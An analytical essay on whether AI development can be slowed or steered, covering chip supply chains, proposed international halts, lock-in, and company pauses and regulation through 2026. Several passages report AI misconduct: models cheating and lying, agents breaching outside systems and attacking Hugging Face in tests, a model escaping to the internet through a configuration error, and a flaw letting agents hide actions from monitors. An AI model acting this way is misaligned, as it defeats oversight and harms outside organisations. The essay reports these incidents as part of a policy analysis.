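A breakthrough in methods directly affects only the first stage. Factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of firms that buy AI. They found about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is safety. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

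If AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, rather than when a laboratory develops it, hospitals, courts, employers and regulators can all influence them. AI would then be about as steerable as earlier general-purpose technologies. Nobody would have to control the pace of invention, and invention is the stage that governments find hardest to influence.

AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may spend years approving a prediction tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones without asking anyone. AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies face few of the barriers in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the productivity of a whole economy, which depends on the typical firm, so slow firms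 hold it back. AI Futures Project is right about a military race or an attack on a power grid, where the outcome depends on whoever moves first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, noting that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the gradual arrival of AI's effects does not show that they are continuous with the effects of past technologies. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, describes a process that could take decades but has never happened before. Slow diffusion gives people more time to respond, but it also gives a technology more time to become entrenched, as the car did in Collingridge's example.

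### Evidence since 2025

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still following the usual course of a new technology.

| What would count as a break with the past | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simple forecasts of performance suddenly fail | Makrehchi found that they still worked in 2025 |
| AI materially improves its own training without human oversight | Developers report that AI does more of their research, under supervision |
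| Harm grows faster than oversight | Agents broke into outside systems during tests, and developers then tightened controls |
| Compute, energy and data stop being limits | All three still constrained development in 2025 |
| Change overwhelms jobs, schools and law within months, instead of leaving them years to adapt | Unemployment is low, with signs of harm to younger workers |

AI still looks mostly normal on these five tests, and its limited use at work also suggests this. But the tests are biased toward that result. AI would pass the first test if its growth were steady and predictable, however fast, and AI Futures Project expects growth to be continuous but very steep. In the scenario described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI could pass all five tests for years because nothing has to fail suddenly.

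The second test matters most to the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics. In 2025 the pair wrote that AI was nowhere close to improving itself in a loop, and that such a loop would not produce superintelligence anyway because obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. In a footnote they accepted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI did start improving itself in a loop. Developers' reports since then have strengthened their critics' case on how AI is built, but the evidence on how the rest of the economy uses it still mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor.

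## What could make AI easier to control than earlier technologies?

Building the most capable AI models still takes chips, electricity and money on a scale that is hard to hide, whereas most of the difficulty in controlling AI comes from finished software, which anyone can copy. The companies that build these models also usually run them on their own computers. Warnings about AI came unusually early, and some researchers think early choices about it could last far longer than early choices about the steam engine did.

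### A few factories

Several companies design AI chips, but TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the advanced ones, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC relies on machines that etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. Three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. By comparison, DuPont made only about a quarter of the world's CFCs. A government with authority over either TSMC or ASML could therefore cut off most of the supply of new AI chips.

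Training a leading model is also hard to hide because it can take 100,000 chips or more. That many chips would cost $3.4 billion at $34,000 each, the release price of Nvidia's H100 chip in 2022. They would draw about 100 megawatts before cooling, at about 1,000 watts each. Persuasion reports that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

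The factories that make AI chips mostly make chips for other products, so closing them would stop production of those too. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity in 2024 and 2025, while much of the rest went into phones and personal computers. But the same four companies used over 90 per cent of the fast memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Inspectors could therefore probably count AI chips by tracking the memory and packaging, without interfering much with phone production.

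The most detailed plan for using this supply chain comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. No one could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

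### Why the advantage may shrink

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations, small enough to need no approval, could match what took 10²⁴ operations at the start. They therefore want to restrict research into better methods as well. AI Impacts expects such research to slow dramatically during a long halt, because money and talent would move to other industries. That is plausible, but companies still running existing models would want to make them cheaper, and some of what they learned might help train new ones.

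Some chips also evade American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. A thousand H100s working together could do 10²⁴ operations in under two weeks. China has its own manufacturing chain for Huawei's chips, which made up about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

Controls on chips do nothing about models that people have already downloaded, the best of which are only months behind the frontier. Aguirre (2024), who also wants limits on computing, notes in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that building on an existing model can take much less computation than starting from scratch. A limit would have to count the computation used to train the original model, or developers could get around it by retraining a published one.

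Developers may not need a single large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that companies had already trained several frontier models across more than one site, and that start-ups were training smaller ones over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest collaborative training run over the internet so far. Participants could join and leave freely, and ordinary internet connections were fast enough because participants sent each other heavily compressed updates at long intervals. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Using the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years earlier.

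| Training run | Approximate operations | Under the proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s for a week | 10²² | Allowed without approval up to about this size |
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Illegal |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both free to download, so the proposed limit is already below what the public has.

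AI's supply chain is currently narrower than that of almost any other technology governments have tried to control, though it may not stay that way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, inspectors could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. This addresses part of the problem because spreading a training run over a hundred sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, but it works less well if that number keeps falling.

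### Warnings before the danger

People warned about AI decades before anyone could build the systems they feared. Aguirre quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in the early 1950s that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". By contrast, cars, CFCs and social media were all in use before anyone seriously warned about the harms that later led to regulation.

Some of the people building AI share the concern, which is also unusual. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

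Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a disputed warning only partly solves Collingridge's problem of predicting a technology's harms early. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs described a chemical process that other scientists could check. Warnings about AI have been much less specific. Garfinkel noted in a 2018 talk that people worried about AI gave quite different reasons for it. In the standard story, a single system suddenly became far more capable than any other and then received a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. In practice, developers usually shape a system's behaviour while it is becoming more capable. A reader of the talk replied that either order could end in catastrophe. Even if so, a regulator needs to know which order to expect, because it affects what to test and when.

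Some concerns about AI have become easier to check. Researchers had long predicted that AI systems would exploit loopholes in the goals people gave them, and today's models sometimes do so in tests. These results help researchers understand current models, but they do not show whether more capable ones would cause a catastrophe.

Early warnings don't necessarily lead to restraint, because believing that a technology is both dangerous and unstoppable can be a reason to try to build it first. Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, runs an AI company partly because he believes others would build superintelligence without him. Grace (2022) notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that many people from the AI safety community have gone to work on making AI more capable, and that some run companies that do this.

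### Changing a model after release

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, users complained that it had become excessively flattering, and the company withdrew the update within days. By contrast, the first American car safety standards applied only to new cars, and older ones stayed on the road until their owners scrapped them.

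OpenAI had not meant to make the model flatter people, though. Scher and colleagues explain that developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Training sets the weights automatically, and nobody knows how to edit them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to stop them, and users can find ways around the models' restrictions.

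Garfinkel is less pessimistic about training. He points out that machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody could write down exact rules for either, so it isn't obvious why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn. He and the pessimists can both be right, because training can greatly improve a model's usual behaviour without making it reliable. Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day and misbehaves in one in 1,000. If retraining reduces this to one in 100,000, the number of daily failures falls from 100,000 to 1,000. That would be a great success if the failures were rude answers, but it would not be enough if a single failure could help someone start an epidemic.

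Withdrawing a model is more dependable than retraining it, because it works even if nobody understands what went wrong. But users can become attached to a model. When OpenAI removed an older one from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company soon restored it for paying customers. The company also decides whether to withdraw a model, so a government that wants one withdrawn needs the legal power to order it.

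### Could early choices last?

Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 had little leverage over the present partly because little of what he could have arranged would have lasted. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on Forethought's website, argues that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can. According to the paper, people could then set up an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

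Institutions have usually changed because their founders died, their successors wanted something else, or a rival overthrew them. AI systems would not have to age. An institution could keep exact copies of systems that understood its original goals, and consult them in any dispute about what those goals meant. An institution whose work was all done by AI would not need to win over each new generation of staff. And if the world's main economic and military powers had agreed to create the institution, no outsider would be strong enough to overthrow it.

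Storing the goals accurately would be the easy part. Suppose each bit of a digital file has a one in a million chance of going wrong in any year. If the institution keeps nine copies and corrects them every year by majority vote, an error survives only if at least five copies fail at the same place in the same year. The chance of that is about 126 × 10⁻³⁰ per bit per year, so even a file of a trillion bits would probably last for trillions of years. The calculation assumes the copies fail independently, which would not be true of sabotage.

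The harder part is building AI that reliably pursues the goals an institution's founders chose. If training remains as unreliable as it is now, the institution might preserve goals that nobody intended. The paper also argues only that such an institution is possible, and it would take a further argument to show that anyone is likely to create one. But if the paper is right, the founders would have far more influence over the distant future than anyone had in 1780.

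In 2018, Garfinkel had already expressed doubts about lock-in. He could think of very few human choices that had lasted for many centuries, apart from some about the major religions, and even fewer whose effects people could have judged in advance. He also didn't expect any truly irreversible decisions about AI soon. If people handed control to machines over the course of a thousand years, he said, work done today would probably have little effect on how that happened.

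*AGI and Lock-in* has a reasonable answer to the lack of historical examples, since earlier societies had no means of doing what it describes. It helps much less with the problem of foresight. If the British government of 1780 had been able to fix its institutions permanently, it would have preserved slavery in the colonies and kept the vote restricted to a small minority of men. Most people in power at the time would have thought this acceptable, and the abolitionists could never have ended slavery.

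That makes the case for preventing lock-in stronger than the case for choosing what to lock in. Keeping later generations free to change course doesn't require knowing what they will value. The possibility of lock-in also makes the Collingridge dilemma more severe. Late control of cars was slow and costly, but late control of AI might be impossible after a successful lock-in.

### The case for a worldwide halt

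Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, believe that a worldwide halt is feasible. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, they point out that governments already restrict nuclear power, new medicines, housing and even hairdressing. They think many of these restrictions are excessive, but that governments could obstruct something truly dangerous in the same way.

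Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a ban could be narrow. People could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and governments could exempt medical AI that stayed within limits. Few people own dozens of advanced AI chips, so most would notice only that their chatbots had stopped improving. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* adds that stopping AI chip production would be simple, because inspectors would need to watch only a few suppliers. Yudkowsky and Soares would also build off switches into the chips for regulators to use in an emergency, though they accept that this would not be enough if a dangerous system gave no warning.

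Hairdresser licensing is a poor precedent for an AI treaty, because a country that licenses its hairdressers doesn't give other countries a military advantage. A halt to AI would have to include rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

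Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no country can benefit from superintelligence if it kills everyone, so the main obstacle is that leaders don't understand the danger. Understanding it would remove the incentive to race, but only for leaders who were convinced. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* accepts that some governments might not be convinced, and calls for strict enforcement. The argument that a ban is feasible therefore depends heavily on the prediction that superintelligence would cause human extinction, which many experts do not share.

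Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, has no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI is wise, but thinks people dismissed the idea too quickly. She argues that economic pressure to develop a technology is often weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The delay is a weak precedent for AI because investors are already spending enormous sums on it.

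Her better argument is about races. In one of her models, two rivals each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building it lowers the builder's result by 1. If only one builds it and nothing goes wrong, the builder takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds it, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10. The table gives one side's average result.

| Own choice | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
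|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so both will refrain from building if each is confident that the other will too. In an ordinary arms race, each side does best by building regardless of what the other does.

The result depends on the assumed costs and the chance of disaster. With these costs, a side whose rival refrains is better off refraining too only if the chance of disaster is above 45 per cent. Grace reports that the median researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. But as she says, extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building an AI. If the disaster costs 100, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent. A side that expects its rival to build should still build too, unless the chance of disaster is above 90 per cent, because the model assumes that a second builder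 adds no danger. Even governments that fear AI may therefore need proof that their rivals have stopped.

### The powers a halt would need

Verifying and enforcing limits on AI would require powers that some critics fear more than AI itself. AI Impacts quotes two of them. Nora Belrose thinks the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, and Matthew Barnett expects that an indefinite pause would require a worldwide police state. Barnett accepts that a police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence showed that a catastrophe was imminent.

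MIRI's plan would give states considerable powers, though it involves no world government. Inspectors would have continuing access to AI chips, and governments would monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do the forbidden research. According to MIRI's *Summary*, if nothing else worked, states would have the right to make narrow cyber or military attacks on sites developing superintelligence.

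Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse some of these powers, but argue that without a halt, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a much greater concentration of power. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. Under the plan, a government with many AI chips in supervised sites would also be well placed to build superintelligence if it abandoned the agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might then have little time to respond.

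AI Impacts replies to Belrose and Barnett that ordinary institutions have held back technologies such as nuclear power for about 50 years without a police state. Barnett has agreed that regulation might sustain a 50-year pause in AI research, but thinks a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic. They disagree mainly about much longer halts, for which there is very little historical evidence.

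The powers needed would also depend on how much computing dangerous AI required. As long as it takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can concentrate on factories and data centres. If an ordinary home computer were ever enough, they would have to monitor homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and say it would be wrong, so they want to restrict research before that point. The objection about dangerous powers is therefore much stronger against an indefinite halt than against one lasting a few years.

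## What have attempts to slow or steer AI achieved so far?

Nobody has tried anything close to the worldwide halt that MIRI proposes. But by early December 2026, there had been enough smaller attempts to hold AI back or redirect it to compare with the historical record.

| Attempt | Kind | Who decided | What was to end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on selling AI chips to China | Slowdown in one country | US government | Nothing stated | Since October 2022, with some easing |
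| Open letter on the largest training runs, 2023 | Conditional pause | Signatories with no power to impose it | Shared safety rules, after at least six months | Never began |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Conditional pause | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards | Two weeks, with its largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments, August 2026 | Slowdown | Anthropic | Anthropic's own judgement | Several weeks |
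| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | Conditional pause | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards | 11 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Block on one release | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgement | Past the planned date in October 2026 |
| Anthropic's next model | Conditional pause | Anthropic | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | Steering | EU lawmakers | No end planned | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
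| White House accord | Steering | President Trump and six companies | No end planned | Since September 2026 |

### From an open letter to an 11-day pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company four months later.

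Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a version of Hanson's objection that people can't learn during a pause, and it is a fair point about research. But the letter also asked for rules and auditors, and people could have worked on those without a more capable model.

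During a test in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations, paused some of its riskier training environments. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier in August as "sort of paused", though the companies had no formal agreement. Within weeks, both companies had released new models.

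In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in a widely used compression program, and attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore led to repairs, at least one of which also protected people outside the company.

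It is less clear that OpenAI was ready to resume. In October two groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself decided when to resume with its models, whereas outside authorities decided when the Boeing 737 MAX could fly again.

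OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests. Withholding a model from the public is different from not building it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. That would reduce misuse by customers but do much less to prevent accidents inside a laboratory, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

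### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed a longer delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the expensive first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a very large dataset. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the six-week delay, and that it is "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

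UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, so the pause will delay Anthropic's progress by somewhat less than six weeks. Amodei said he would extend the pause if he was not satisfied by January.

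Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. In October, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Meanwhile, it released new models in September and November. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

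The delay may not have cost much either. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian business report, says that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which only 27 per cent, or about $2.4 billion, went on serving uses that earn revenue. The rest paid for training, research and free users, among other things, so training more slowly could improve the company's finances for a while. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the delay. Anthropic may well have acted for the reasons it gave, but investors didn't seem to mind the delay, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept one they opposed.

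### Chips and buildings

The American export controls have lasted far longer than any company's pause, but they restrict a rival, China. They limit its access to advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, while American companies can still buy as many chips as they can afford. Washington has also loosened the controls at times. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

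ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models' answers, published research and methods that others have already shown to work. The export controls probably account for part of the gap, since ChinaTalk notes that China is short of chips, but nobody knows how much. The controls also give Huawei a protected market, much as Britain's ban on exporting machinery protected Belgian machine-makers.

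In the United States, the firmest blocks have been on data centres. Texas has paused grid approvals for them, and in August 2025 the city of St Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting applications for new ones for a year. A data centre needs permission to use land, water and power, and like a pipeline, it can be stopped if any one of these is refused. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, of which $18 billion were blocked and the rest delayed.

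People who oppose data centres mostly object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, so any slowing of AI is a side effect. Developers can also build elsewhere. After Tucson's council rejected a large data centre in August 2025, its developer continued with a site outside the city. Texas is harder to avoid because it is so large and runs most of its own grid. Even there, the pause affects new capacity and leaves existing data centres running.

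### Bans on time, duties late

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious attempt to steer AI that people already use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Companies may use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and lending, but they must manage the risks, keep records and have people oversee the system.

The bans took effect in February 2025, as planned. The duties for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but a few days before the deadline the EU amended the law to postpone most of them to December 2027. It gave AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028, a year later than planned. The technical standards for companies to follow were not ready, and many companies had lobbied for more time. The amendment also banned using AI to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent,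 and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

This fits Schelling's argument that a flat prohibition is easier to agree on than a limit of degree. But the difference may have more to do with cost than with clarity, because the bans cost European businesses very little, while the postponed duties affect thousands of them. If the new date holds, the main duties will begin more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the law, which is about as long as steering has usually taken.

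American states have written narrower laws. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois has passed an audit law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports audits but doubts they will be effective. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. An auditor can check whether a company follows its plan, but will find nothing wrong if the plan is undemanding.

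Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is even less demanding, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Every producer might accept rules this mild, and all six companies did. But the accord does poorly on the third test of steering, because the major laboratories already tested their models and some already used outside evaluators.

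Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to thezvi, the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. METR and Redwood found a way to avoid monitoring at OpenAI, which suggests that this access would be useful.

### Should governments steer AI towards helping workers?

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that powerful people chose the direction of the Industrial Revolution, and they want governments to choose a better direction for AI. In 2023, with the economist David Autor, they proposed taxing labour and equipment more equally, giving workers more say over new technology, and paying for research into AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them.

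They worry most about what they call "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without saving much money. Suppose a cashier costs a shop 100 a day. If a self-checkout machine costs 40, the shop saves 60, which it can spend on lower prices or more staff, and that creates work elsewhere. If the machine costs 95, the cashier still loses the job, but the shop saves only 5, which creates much less work elsewhere.

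The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* that governments can't know which technologies are so-so. It says officials would have to predict whether people will use a tool to help with a task or to do all of it, how much more productive it will make firms, and whether those firms or their suppliers will then hire more people. A marketing worker, for example, can use the same AI tool to correct a brochure or to write it. Officials would also have to guess which later inventions might depend on the tool. Four years after building the laser, its inventor still called it "a solution seeking a problem".

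EIG's historical example is the automatic telephone switch, which replaced one of the most common jobs for American women. Many operators ended up in worse-paid work or none. But younger women found other jobs without a lasting loss of wages, and the switches led to modern digital networks. EIG concludes that governments should help the workers who lose their jobs and not restrict the technology. It also fears that the few companies able to build leading models would end up writing any rules, because they know far more than the regulators, and would use those rules to keep out competitors.

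These are strong objections to officials approving or rejecting individual tools, but weaker objections to changing taxes. Suppose a worker earns 80 and the employer pays 20 in tax, while a machine costs 90 plus 4 in tax. The firm buys the machine because 94 is less than 100, even though the worker is cheaper before tax. If both faced a tax of 12 per cent, the worker would cost 89.6 and the machine 100.8, so the firm would keep the worker. Nobody has to predict anything about the machine. But the change affects only close choices, so it would not save a job that AI could do for a tenth of the cost.

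EIG accepts that public money helped to create the internet and GPS, but says the people who award research grants don't try to predict the effect on jobs. Germany's solar subsidies are a better precedent for steering, because the government paid for a particular result and got it. But nobody has a measure comparable to the price of a solar panel for whether an AI system helps workers or replaces them. Most of these ideas are still proposals, so neither side can point to results.

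### Promises to slow down together

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and said it would no longer pause if a competitor was close behind. A report summarised by Fudan University gives the usual argument against pausing alone, which is that the laboratory would fall behind and achieve little for safety. Anthropic's later delay was therefore voluntary.

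In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that they wanted the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In August, thezvi reviewed the debate in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and thought that news of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many more people.

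Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He proposed that companies allow embedded evaluators, and that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto contrasts this with how governments responded. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. The US and Chinese governments did agree later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

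In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to pass a law requiring companies to assess risks, accept outside tests and embedded evaluators, and observe "speed limits". According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, one of these limits would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

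Such a wait matters more as AI speeds up. If each model takes 180 days to produce the next, a 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, a 60-day wait would triple it, while a 14-day wait would lengthen it by less than half. The rule depends on distinguishing capabilities work from safety work, which Anthropic exempts from its own wait. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

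On the same day, OpenAI published a rival plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve. Progress would be measured partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without crossing a limit. Diario TI adds that the plan names nobody to check compliance, and that the main difference between the plans is whether companies or the law would decide.

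Both plans reject stopping AI development. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In thezvi's view, Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined, because his stated reasons don't make that clear.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by serious negotiations with China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. In September Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks it would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in America alone could not be long enough.

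ChinaTalk's analysis partly answers him, because that lead is not a fixed amount of time that a slowdown would use up. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for models to learn from. Limiting American companies' compute might also set them back less than it seems. If each step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, a company that gives up half its compute loses only about a third of a step. This helps with a slowdown of months, but much less with one of several years, because China would eventually catch up and nothing would then stop it from advancing on its own.

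### How much already depends on AI?

Spending and borrowing for AI are growing much faster than the rules that govern it. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than a year earlier, though not all of it is for AI. According to Világgazdaság, AI-related borrowers had issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026. The largest technology companies accounted for $279 billion of this, over two and a half times what they had issued in all of 2025. At an assumed average interest rate of 6 per cent, borrowers would owe $30 billion a year on $500 billion of debt, even if training new models were banned.

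Revenue is harder to establish. Világgazdaság repeats a press report that OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and might spend $45 billion more than it took in. In September another press report put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The second figure is higher because it projects recent sales over a full year, and OpenAI is growing fast. Both figures are unaudited, and neither suggests that the company could easily afford to slow down.

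The public also has a growing financial stake in AI. Anthropic's listing in November raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News calls the largest in history. Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), an AFP report, says optimism about AI had been the main reason share prices rose over the past year. People who own shares may therefore lose money if AI slows down, even if they have never used a chatbot.

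Some of the money has gone into politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. The industry's opponents have won at least one large fight. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

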